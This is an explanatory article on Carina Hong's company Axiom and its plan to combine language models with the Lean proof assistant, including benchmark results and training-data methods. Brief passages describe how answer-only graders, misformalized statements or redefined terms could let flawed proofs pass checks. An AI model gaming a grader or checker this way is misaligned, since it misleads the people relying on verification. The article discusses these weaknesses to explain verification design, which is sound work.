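# Carina Hong's plan to build an AI mathematician from language models and Lean

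## The plan and the tools it uses

Carina Hong uses the term "AI mathematician" for a computer system that proves theorems, proposes new ones and learns from both. Hong is the founder and chief executive of Axiom, a startup that has been trying to build one since 2025. Her plan combines large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with Lean, a programming language. The models write mathematical arguments in ordinary prose, but some of the arguments are wrong. In Lean, people or machines can write out a proof so completely that a computer can check every step. The hope is that the models will supply ideas and Lean will catch their errors.

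Hong studied mathematics and physics at MIT and neuroscience at Oxford, and won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research in mathematics, according to Thought Economics, which interviewed her soon after December 2025. Axiom was founded in March 2025 and had 17 employees that December, many from the research laboratories of Meta and Google, according to Ngo's *Building math AI startup* (2025). The staff includes François Charton, who trains neural networks to find mathematical objects, and the number theorist Ken Ono, who once taught Hong. Axiom raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025), and then $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to the same site's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026).

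### Language models and Lean

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. To answer a question, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better and on problems whose answers a machine can grade. The basic procedure does not distinguish a valid step from one that only resembles the valid steps in the training data. Hong made this complaint in Turing Post's *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, an interview from late 2025. She compared the models to a mathematician's secretary, good at finding a citation in an old paper but poor at producing new mathematics. Her colleagues similarly described language models in Axiom's *Attacking Hard Open Problems* as very good at remixing existing knowledge and weak at going beyond it.

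Language models can produce new mathematics in prose, but somebody still has to check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by one of its models, and only around 45% of them came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

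To see what Lean adds, take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. An informal proof is short. An even number is twice some whole number, so write the two numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number. In Lean the same theorem and proof could look like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
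    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines, up to the `:=`, are the statement, and the rest is the proof. The statement introduces two integers m and n, the hypothesis `hm` that m is twice some integer a, the hypothesis `hn` that n is twice some integer b, and the claim that some integer c exists with m + n = 2c. In the proof, the two `obtain` lines extract a and b from the hypotheses. The last line gives a + b as c and calls `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple integer arithmetic, to check the equation.

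Lean expands these instructions into a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks. The check relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a statement corresponds to a type (a kind of data) and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces data of that type. Here the program takes two integers, m and n, with evidence that each is even, and returns a third integer c with evidence that m + n = 2c. The kernel checks the proof much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't use text where a number is required.

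Small changes to the example show what Lean will and won't accept. If the last line has a + b + 1 instead of a + b, Lean rejects the proof because the equation is false. If the author replaces the last line with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, Lean accepts the file but warns that the proof is incomplete. If the author changes the statement itself by leaving out the 2 in the conclusion, so that it reads `∃ c, m + n = c`, Lean will accept a proof of it (take c to be m + n). The proof is valid, but the theorem now holds for any two integers and has nothing to do with evenness. This is a misformalization, a Lean statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim. Lean cannot detect it because the English sentence is not part of its input. The advice from Xena is therefore that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers should run some tests first if an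 AI wrote it.

Mathematicians working in Lean usually build on Mathlib, its main shared library of mathematics, whose theorems any new proof can cite. In late 2025 Hong described Mathlib's coverage of algebra and analysis as wonderful, and that of geometry, topology and partial differential equations as much thinner. Where coverage is thin, a prover has to build the missing groundwork before it can prove the target theorem.

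### The parts of the system

Hong told Turing Post that an AI mathematician needs a prover, a knowledge base, and a conjecturer. The prover takes a statement and produces a proof in which every step can be checked. She contrasted this with grading a model on its final number, because a machine can confirm that 957 is 957 without examining the reasoning. The knowledge base is a network of definitions and theorems linked by citation. It records what is already known and grows as the prover proves new statements. The conjecturer is a model that proposes new statements for the prover to attempt.

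Translation connects these parts. Autoformalization turns prose into Lean, and what Hong calls auto-informalization turns Lean back into prose. She told Thought Economics that autoformalization is at least as important as proving. It matters because most of the mathematics a knowledge base should contain exists only in prose, as do most of the questions people would ask the system. Autoformalization is also hard, partly because models have so little Lean code to learn from.

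A toy problem shows how the parts work together. Suppose the knowledge base already contains the theorem about even numbers. The conjecturer varies it and proposes that the sum of two odd numbers is odd. Before the prover starts, the system searches for counterexamples, a check Hong included in her description, and finds 1 + 1 = 2. The conjecturer then proposes that the sum of two odd numbers is even, which survives the search. Autoformalization turns this sentence into a Lean statement with the hypotheses m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1. The prover first offers a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and Lean rejects the proof because m + n is 2a + 2b + 2. The prover then offers a + b + 1, and Lean accepts. The theorem enters the knowledge base, where later proofs can cite it, and auto-informalization writes it up in English. Both the failed and the successful attempt also serve as training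 signals for the prover and the conjecturer.

Axiom's real cases have mostly covered the middle of this route. In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, a spring 2026 conversation with one of the company's investors, Hong described a professor in Germany emailing an unsolved problem at 10 a.m. By 2 p.m., she said, AxiomProver, the company's system for turning problems in ordinary language into Lean statements and proofs, had produced a complete Lean proof without human help. A person supplied the question, so the conjecturer had no role. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger job, in which its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalize in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. This was a major feat of autoformalization and proving,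 but human mathematicians had chosen the theorem and laid out the argument decades earlier.

Another part of Axiom's work does not use Lean. Its discovery team trains small, specialized models to construct mathematical objects, such as graphs with unusual properties. One of its tools, PatternBoost, repeatedly generates many candidates, keeps the best and trains a model on them to generate better ones. The team used it to find counterexamples to a 30-year-old conjecture in graph theory. In the larger plan, a counterexample would keep the prover from trying to prove a false statement, and a family of examples could suggest a true one. So far, turning examples into conjectures has involved people. Hong told Turing Post that mathematicians working with Charton saw a pattern in the objects his models generated and formed the conjectures themselves.

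### Why Hong started in 2025

Hong and Axiom have given the same three reasons for the timing since the company's first months: language models had become much better at reasoning in prose, they had become good at writing code, and Lean had matured into a usable language. These reasons appear in the company's launch essay, *Building The Reasoning Engine at Axiom*, and in the summary of Hong's interview on TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025).

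The second reason matters because a Lean proof is code. At each point in a proof, infinitely many lines could come next, and almost all of them are useless. A model that has learned to program gives most of its probability to a few plausible lines, which makes the search manageable. Hong was more specific about the third reason in spring 2026, when she told Madrona that Lean 4, the current version, became much more workable for engineers after September 2023. She added that it was still slow and surprisingly hard to work with, which is why Axiom built AXLE, a hosted service for checking and manipulating Lean proofs.

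To explain why better prose reasoning should help a company that wants formal proofs, Hong cites a method from 2022. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2023), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a paper they had first posted the previous October, used informal proofs to guide an automated prover. They worked in Isabelle, an older proof assistant than Lean, and assumed that each problem already came with a correct formal statement. One of their examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The method has three steps:

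1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof. For this problem it might complete the square: 28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28, which is positive because a square is never negative.
2. **Sketch.** A language model turns the draft into a formal outline. The outline states the identity, then the fact that the right-hand side is positive, then the inequality, and leaves a gap where each justification belongs.
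3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries to fill each gap separately. Expanding a bracket or using the fact that squares are not negative is well within its reach, even when the whole problem is not.

As *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* explains, the draft can contain errors as long as it helps produce a good outline, because the proof assistant checks the final result. On a set of competition problems, these outlines raised the automated prover's success rate from 20.9% to 39.3%, and drafts by a language model helped almost as much as drafts by people. Those rates are now outdated. In December 2025, AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the Putnam, a famously hard undergraduate competition, eight of them within the time limit.

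Hong concludes from the method that, if informal reasoning supplies the draft, every improvement in competitors' general-purpose models also makes a formal prover better. She cited OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, as one such improvement. She also distinguished her approach from AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 system, which searched for formal proofs with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. She thought this too expensive for a startup and doubted that it was the only way. Relying on better informal models also has a drawback for Axiom, because the laboratories that build the best ones can write Lean sketches too. Nearly half of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code.

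### What Hong wants the system to be

In late 2025 Hong said that she preferred "superintelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). She pictured the world's problems as a plate, with the easy ones in the middle and the hardest ones, such as curing cancer or writing a prize-winning novel, at different points on the rim. In this picture, AGI builders push outward in every direction at once, while Axiom heads straight for one point on the rim. She wants an AI mathematician better than any human, even if it is bad at poetry.

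By spring 2026 Hong was also defending the slogan "math is AGI", which she explained to Madrona as a claim about where to start. The Curry–Howard correspondence makes mathematics and code two forms of the same thing, so a system that masters proof should be able to write and verify software. Verified software can then control machines in the physical world, and she expects the method to spread from there to everything else. She also thinks mathematics is a practical place to start, because experiments don't have to wait for a laboratory and the shortage of data exposes obstacles early. Mathematical training data is also nearly free, while data on hardware and commercial software is valuable to its owners.

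This argument depends mainly on skill in mathematics carrying over to other fields. Hong's main evidence is Verina, a benchmark in which a system must prove in Lean that programs are correct. Axiom's prover solved 187 of 189 problems, and she said two rival provers solved 11 or 12%. This is strong evidence for the first step, from mathematics to software, but little evidence for the later ones, because a proof about a program in Lean is still a Lean proof. In the same conversation, Hong conceded that this kind of training would not produce a good writer.

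Hong told Madrona that her main motive for wanting verification had never been to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. When she first looked into formal proof, around 2022 or 2023, she assumed that people would bring hallucination under control anyway. SiliconANGLE described Axiom's pitch in March 2026 as a way to eliminate hallucinations, and Hong does sometimes use that argument herself. She had told Thought Economics that the persistent risk of hallucination makes it harder to be consistently correct using informal methods.

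Hong prefers to justify verification by the growth it allows. "Verification to me is about scaling brilliance, compounding brilliance," she said in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, a podcast of June 2026. Her example was Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who wrote down remarkable formulas by intuition until G. H. Hardy persuaded him to prove them. Proofs scaled his brilliance by letting other mathematicians trust and use his results, and compounded it by giving him and his successors a reliable basis for further work. A machine would benefit in the same two ways, since each proof that Lean accepts can become a training example, and later proofs can cite the theorem it establishes. Hong now holds that general intelligence cannot come about without this kind of verification, telling Latent Space, "We do not believe there is any other possible future."

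## Whether mathematical AI needs formal proof

Almost everyone agrees that Lean is useful for checking a finished proof. They disagree about whether a system should also use it during training and while searching for a proof. Hong told Madrona, "It's almost like a religion," and said she cannot persuade people who work on informal mathematics to look at the formal kind. She favors a hybrid in which models reason in prose and Lean scores their output. The big general-purpose laboratories have relied mainly on prose, though Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs directly in Lean.

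### What Lean adds to training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest grader for mathematics compares the final answer with a known one and does not check the reasoning behind it.

Suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive, and the model writes:

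1. A sum of two positive terms is smallest when the terms are equal.
2. Here the terms are equal when x = 1.
3. So the smallest value is 1 + 1 = 2.

The answer is right, but step 1 is false as a general rule. A grader that checks only the answer gives this attempt full marks, so training makes the model more likely to use the rule again, and the rule will fail on other problems. With x + 4/x², for example, the two terms are equal when x is about 1.59, which gives a total of about 3.17, but x = 2 gives a smaller total of 3.

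To solve the original problem in Lean, the model has to prove that x + 1/x is never below 2 and that it equals 2 for some x. Step 2 proves the second part. The first part depends on step 1, which is false, so any proof of step 1 will contain an error. Lean will locate the error, and the attempt will earn no reward. Another attempt might use the identity x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x, whose right-hand side is never negative when x is positive. Lean accepts this proof, and training reinforces a valid argument. A system that scores the parts of a proof separately can reward the first attempt for step 2 while penalizing step 1.

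Hong infers that a model learns more from each example this way. She told Thought Economics that pairing prose with a verifiable language lets a smaller model perform well with less computing power, and that purely informal methods would probably need far more resources to match it. The advantage should be largest in research, where the goal is usually a proof and there is no final number to compare.

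Laboratories that train on prose can do better than answer-only grading, though, by having a second model read and mark the whole argument. It would probably catch the error in step 1 above. It is harder to know how many subtle errors it would miss, and whether the first model would learn to write flawed proofs that the grader accepts. Lean doesn't have this weakness, as long as the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

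Axiom's efficiency also comes partly from training that others did. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Hong, describes AxiomProver as a group of off-the-shelf foundation models that Axiom trained further on Lean. Those models had already learned from huge amounts of prose and code, so a count of the Lean examples alone leaves out most of the system's training data.

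### The case for prose

The best argument for prose is that there is so much of it. Hong concedes that formal data is scarcer than informal data, which is itself scarce next to code. Prose also covers every branch of mathematics, while AxiomProver, according to ZenML, does poorly in areas where Mathlib has little material, such as differential geometry. A model writing prose can use the same definitions as human authors.

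Prose is also much shorter than Lean. On problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam, AxiomProver and Axiom's own mathematicians had the same idea, which takes a couple of paragraphs to explain in English. The Lean proof took 2,054 lines and 518 minutes, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). On B4, one of the mathematicians found a solution that fits in a picture, while AxiomProver produced 1,061 lines of case analysis. If a system has to try fifty ideas before one works, it makes sense to try them in prose and formalize only the one that succeeds.

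The laboratories also expect skill at long prose arguments to carry over to subjects that have no equivalent of Lean. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how a three-person team at OpenAI trained an experimental model to think for hours and write out proofs. The model used no external tools and earned a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for high-school students. The team presented the work as a possible step towards artificial general intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the startup Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems that year and ByteDance solved four, but the Lean systems needed the questions written in a form they could handle.

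Hong replies that good prose runs out as the mathematics gets harder. She told Madrona that scraping textbooks and paying experts to write out their reasoning worked "for a bit", up to about high-school level. People who can write model solutions to Olympiad problems are much easier to find than people who can do the same for algebraic geometry at the level of a junior researcher. This is the most specific version of her claim that informal AI would hit a limit, and the results of late 2026 test it fairly directly.

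### Search inside Lean

An unfinished Lean proof has a list of known facts and a list of goals still to prove, and each new line changes these lists. AlphaProof treated this as a game. A neural network proposed next lines and estimated how promising each resulting position was. The search then mostly explored the promising branches, and Lean rejected illegal moves. A branch with no goals left was a complete proof, which could then be used to train the network. DeepMind had used much the same method to master chess and Go.

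Formal proof is attractive because the search doesn't depend on prose arguments that might be wrong. The system can return from a bad line of proof to an earlier step and try something else, and it can keep learning without human solutions to imitate. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 on the IMO problems, one point short of a gold medal.

Apart from the cost, Hong objects that this kind of search is rigid, as she told Madrona. But AxiomProver also searches. ZenML reports that AxiomProver splits a goal into smaller goals, splits those again and backtracks when it gets stuck, and that its proof trees have grown from 40 nodes to 4,000. Hong's objection is to searching mainly line by line. AxiomProver can take larger steps because it also uses prose to suggest intermediate goals.

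It isn't clear why DeepMind shifted its emphasis after AlphaProof. Hong said the Gemini team, which works in prose, became dominant there, but admitted she didn't really know why. She noted that earlier formal projects at OpenAI and Meta had faded when they lost key people or support. She may be right about the internal politics, but OpenAI's 2025 gold-medal score suggests a simpler reason, that prose models were improving very quickly.

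### The Putnam result

Axiom received the Putnam problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began on December 6, 2025. By the end of the exam, at 4 p.m. Pacific time, AxiomProver had solved eight of the twelve. It solved the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days, according to *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's page accompanying the published proofs.

Hong told Thought Economics that the system "scored 90 out of 120", but eight problems at ten points each would give 80. Axiom's posts from that week, reproduced in Blockchain News' *AxiomProver Solves 9 of 12 Putnam Problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker*, account for the difference by listing eight solutions at 3:58 p.m. and a ninth by noon the next day. Assuming full marks for every accepted proof, the score was 80 when the exam ended, 90 the next day and 120 by the end of the week.

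At the end of the exam, AxiomProver had 80 points, behind the top human with 110 and DeepSeek's model, which worked in prose, with 103. AxiomProver reached a perfect score with extra days, and Hong described this to Madrona as the first time a formal system had beaten an informal one. Latent Space fairly points out that nobody knows what the people and the other systems would have scored with more time. However, Lean gives no partial credit, so AxiomProver's 80 points all came from complete proofs.

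The published running times are hard to interpret. AxiomProver solved B1 and B5 during the exam, and each half of the exam lasts three hours, yet the listed times are 270 and 354 minutes. These figures presumably total the time of agents working in parallel. The twelve proofs used about 105 million tokens. Without the same figures for DeepSeek, readers can't tell which method was more efficient.

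Axiom's Putnam result did show that problems can be hard for people and manageable for a machine. Nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve A6, but the system solved it. It also solved B1, a geometry problem, which the staff had not expected because the system had no geometry engine. But Axiom's lead over general models was short. In January 2026, Liu announced an open-source agent that had also solved all twelve problems in Lean (*Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*). It used Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, with no special training in Lean. The problems had been public for six weeks by then, so this was an easier test, but it showed that a general model with the right tools could write the proofs.

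### The Verina result

Axiom scored 187 out of 189 on the benchmark from *Verina* (2025), far above the scores that Hong and her interviewers compared it with, but those scores came from much older models. In an episode released in June 2026, Latent Space compared it with 4.9% for OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. The two specialized provers in the comparison, which scored 11 or 12%, also dated from 2025 or earlier.

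The sources also disagree about what the 187 measures. Latent Space labels it a score for generating proofs, while ZenML says the system wrote both the code and the proof. This matters because ZenML also mentions a competitor that reached 96% when it only had to write the proof.

Newer results show how much the score depends on the model and the rules:

| System | Verina score | Conditions | Source |
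|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 4.9% | 2025 model | Latent Space |
| AxiomProver | 187 of 189 (98.9%) | Budget not given | Latent Space |
| Four general models as plain Lean agents | 59–72% | $30 and three hours per problem; suitable algorithm required | Li and colleagues |
| The same models with joint planning of code and proof | 72–77% | Same limits | Li and colleagues |
| Four newer general models as plain coding agents | 189 of 189 | No web access | *Maestro* |

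The middle rows come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, who noticed that an agent could satisfy some of the formal specifications with an impractically slow program. For example, searching a sorted list by checking every entry in turn gives the right result and is easier to prove correct than the faster method of repeatedly halving the list. They therefore told every agent which kind of algorithm to use. The last row comes from *Maestro* (2026), which tested the Claude models in Claude Code and a GPT model in Codex, both ordinary coding tools, with added instructions for Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 69% as a plain agent under the stricter rules, and its successor, Opus 4.8, solved everything under the looser ones. The better model probably explains some of that gap, but a good part of it must come from the rules.

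By October 2026, Verina scores no longer separated Axiom from its rivals. Verina's tasks are also far easier than those in ordinary software. Li and colleagues built a benchmark from 108 real code libraries, where several functions have to work together, and the best agent solved 22% of it.

### What the general models did in 2026

In June 2026 Hong suggested to Latent Space that the leading laboratories were still not training their models to write Lean directly. However they were trained, the models soon wrote it very well. *Maestro* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in plain Codex, proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in Lean. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each proved four. Opus 5 also proved 667 of 672 past Putnam problems.

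Much of this ability comes from letting a general model see Lean's error messages and try again. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) raised general models' scores from under 10% to 70% on a set of Olympiad problems in Lean by building them into such an agent, while a specialized system scored 48%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents proving every theorem in a benchmark of verified programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark's creators had found proof-writing to be the main obstacle for the best models, and with Lean's feedback it no longer was. These results support Hong's belief that Lean makes models much better at proof, but weaken the idea that only a company specializing in Lean can benefit.

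The research results of that autumn are a harder test because they concern new mathematics. On October 18, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI had the proof in Lean the next day. Here the prose laboratories' plan worked as intended, with formalization following discovery almost immediately. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had released earlier that month were a more mixed case, since fewer than half came with Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of the results came from a simple prompt.

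The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error all lacked Lean code. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean, because if errors were spread at random over the 722 papers, all three would fall among those without Lean about one time in six. A better argument is that Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign. Proofs written by humans can contain errors too. While formalizing a published proof of a theorem about finite groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to a claim the proof relied on, according to Axiom Math's *Selected publications*. Other proofs of the theorem were unaffected.

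In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine describes a long collaboration in which Alpöge's expertise played a major part, until Claude began to outpace him. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. He did not release a readable version, because Claude's attempts to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

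All this is hard to reconcile with the view that models from the laboratories working in prose would stall somewhere above high-school level. Those models went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months. If Hong claimed that general-purpose AI couldn't do research mathematics without a specialized formal prover, she was wrong.

But the Riemann proof is also the best example so far of why Hong wants verification. No team of referees could read 250,000 pages and be confident that every step was right. Lean made it possible for mathematicians to accept the theorem before anyone fully understood the argument, and Quanta Magazine expected them to do so once experts had confirmed that the code worked. The rival laboratories have moved towards Hong's position on verification. They use Lean heavily, and may have no alternative for the largest proofs.

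It remains uncertain whether the models needed Lean during training. A model could learn to reason from prose and use Lean only to check its work, or it could learn to reason partly from Lean's feedback. The published proofs look the same either way. Hong's claim about learning more from each example depends on the answer, and her claim that general intelligence requires verification depends on it even more.

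### What a fair comparison would need

No contest so far has given both sides the same problems, time and computing power. The Putnam came closest on problems, but AxiomProver's perfect score took extra days. The biggest difference is in computing power. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes companies setting thousands of agents to work on a single problem, which a startup could rarely afford. Specialized provers can be expensive to run too. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports a perfect score on the same 672 Putnam problems, at an average of about $74 per problem. The company started with a limit of $100 per problem and raised it for those still unsolved, one of which cost $1,469.

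The tests by Li and colleagues are a better model because they gave every agent the same instructions, software, budget and time limit. But the researchers ran each combination only once, so luck could explain some of the smaller differences. A contest between prose and Lean would also need problems that neither side had seen, each stated in both forms, with experts confirming that the two statements mean the same thing. The organizers would have to decide whether translating a problem into Lean counts against the time limit. They would also need human graders for the prose proofs and a rule for comparing partial credit with Lean's pass-or-fail result.

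That would show which finished system is better, but Hong's main claim is about learning. To test it, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same problems with the same computing power. They would reward the first copy for correct final answers, the second for prose proofs that another model judged sound, and the third for proofs that Lean accepted. They would then test all three copies on new problems, some in Lean and some in prose. If the third copy did better only on the Lean problems, Axiom would have good reason to train its prover that way, but Hong's larger claim about reasoning would still lack support.

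## How to get enough formal proofs to train on

Training a model on Lean takes a lot of Lean code, and in late 2025 there was very little. Hong told Turing Post that there were more than a trillion tokens of Python code and probably about 10 million of Lean, a ratio of about 100,000 to one. Her Lean figure may be low, since Mathlib alone had roughly two million lines by then, or 20 million tokens at ten tokens a line. Even with that higher figure, there would be about 50,000 times as much Python as Lean.

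Hong called the problem "chicken and egg". Models are bad at turning prose into Lean because they have seen so little Lean, and there is so little Lean because turning prose into it is hard. She rejected paying experts to write the proofs by hand because it doesn't scale. She put the cost of a worked solution to one Olympiad problem, for use in a benchmark, at $200 to $300. At that rate, a million solutions would cost at least $200 million, as much as Axiom raised in its 2026 funding round, and they would all be at high-school level.

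The problem became much easier to solve during 2026, because general models got good at writing formal proofs using a checker's error messages. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes formalizing a large part of a topology textbook for about $100 in subscription fees. By November, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could use to formalize their own papers. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens a line, that is 13 times as much Lean as Hong thought existed less than a year earlier.

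So the main difficulty now is making sure that the Lean code expresses the intended mathematics and that a model can learn something from it. Producing enough code is less of a problem.

### Translating a theorem and its proof

Autoformalization starts with the statement. The system has to decide what kind of object each symbol stands for, find the right definitions in Mathlib or write new ones, and state any hypothesis the author left implicit. It then writes a Lean theorem with `sorry` where the proof should go.

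Next, the system formalizes the proof. It breaks the argument into smaller claims, much as *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* does, and revises the Lean code for each until no `sorry` remains. Lean will catch mistakes in the proof, but it can't detect a statement that means the wrong thing.

Huang (2026), in *A Quadratic Form Generalization of Rational Dinv*, gives a small example with all the files described. The paper is about dinv, a number that mathematicians compute from staircase-shaped diagrams of boxes. Its Theorem 1.2 equates an algebraic formula, applied to two such diagrams, with a count of certain boxes. The formula contains minus signs, so its value might seem able to drop below zero, but a count can't. In an appendix, Kenny Lau of Axiom explains that AxiomProver received three files:

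- a PDF of the draft paper, including its proofs
- `task.md`, which contained the single line "Prove Theorem 1.2"
- `.environment`, which named the version of Lean to use

AxiomProver returned two files without further help. `problem.lean` contains the definitions and the statement of the theorem, and `solution.lean` contains the complete proof. To check them, a reader pastes both into AXLE, Axiom's hosted Lean service. AXLE confirms that `solution.lean` proves the theorem stated in `problem.lean` and doesn't change any definitions. If it could change them, a solution could redefine both the formula and the count as zero, which would make the theorem easy to prove.

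AxiomProver wrote both files, though, so AXLE cannot show that `problem.lean` expresses Huang's theorem, and a mathematician has to read the file to check. The task was also easier than the one-line instruction suggests, because the draft already contained a proof and Axiom had picked a theorem it thought Mathlib could support.

AXLE can also prepare training data. Axiom's *AXLE* lists functions that extract theorems from a large file, which yields many separate examples, and replace finished proofs with `sorry`, which turns solved theorems back into exercises. The service has handled millions of requests inside the company, some for training models, according to Axiom's *The mathematician's toolbox*. Axiom opened it to the public in March 2026.

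### When the statement is wrong

Take the claim that a − b is never negative. For integers it is false, since 2 − 3 = −1. But a system might translate it using natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 up:

```lean
theorem difference_nonneg (a b : Nat) : 0 ≤ a - b :=
  Nat.zero_le (a - b)
```

Lean accepts this because the natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. If the statement used `Int` instead of `Nat`, it would have no proof. If the developers keep the pair as a training example, the model learns to translate a false sentence about integers into a true theorem about natural numbers.

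A mistranslation can also turn a true claim into a false one. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version allows any natural numbers, including 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. The prover will waste computing time searching for a proof that doesn't exist, but no bad proof will enter the training set. Keeping only translations with a proof that Lean accepts therefore removes many that claim too much, but doesn't filter out those that claim too little.

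Some published Lean code covers much less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the file proved more. But if someone trained a translator on the release as if every paper matched its code, about 13% of the training examples would be wrong.

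Hong concedes that people are bad at specifying what they want. One remedy is to turn the Lean back into English and compare it with the original, although a model may make the same mistake in both directions. Testing small cases takes little effort, and trying a = 2 and b = 3 would have exposed the subtraction error. Using only Mathlib's definitions also helps, because human experts have checked them. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that laid Lean groundwork for the theory of finite groups, states some of its main theorems using only those definitions. When a result involves complicated matrix groups, the project proves a link to a version that is easier to check. Somebody still has to read that version, but this is much less work than reading the proof.

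### Turning verified proofs into training data

Once a system can produce Lean statements, it can manufacture its own training data:

1. Collect statements, either by translating existing problems or by having a conjecturer invent them.
2. Let the prover attempt each one, usually many times.
3. Keep the proofs that Lean accepts.
4. Retrain the prover on them and return to the unsolved statements.

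Suppose, as a made-up example, that the system starts with a million statements and proves 20% of them, using 300 tokens per proof. That gives 200,000 proofs and 60 million tokens, six times Hong's estimate of all existing Lean. If the retrained prover then solves a tenth of the remaining 800,000 statements at 600 tokens each, it adds 80,000 proofs and 48 million tokens. This second batch is smaller but probably more useful, since the original prover could not have produced it.

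The main objection is that correct proofs can still teach a model very little. Lean will accept proofs of 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and a million similar statements. The cycle also favours easy statements, because those are the ones the prover solves. If 150,000 of the first 200,000 proofs were variations on one argument, the 60 million tokens would be far less useful for training than the same number of tokens from varied proofs.

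In *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), Xin, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek ran an early version of this cycle at scale. They translated competition problems into Lean, had a model grade the translations, and threw out statements with contradictory hypotheses, such as x being both above 2 and below 1, because anything follows from a contradiction. Their prover tried to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, so it could drop a false statement as soon as it had disproved it. This produced 8 million statements with proofs. A model trained on them solved 46.3% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, with 64 attempts at each, while GPT-4 solved 23%.

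Lin, Tang and colleagues addressed the problem of triviality more directly in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) by generating problems of steadily increasing difficulty. They also trained the model to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages. Their smaller model scored 84.6% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, ahead of a DeepSeek prover about 80 times its size. Well-chosen data can therefore make up for a model being much smaller, though the training in repair probably helped too.

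### The classification of finite simple groups

Competition problems are short and self-contained, so they give a prover little practice at developing a theory. Axiom's largest project concerns the much longer proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles. In a November 2024 discussion among Lean users, one participant proposed the proof as a standard challenge for AI and thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize something so long (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

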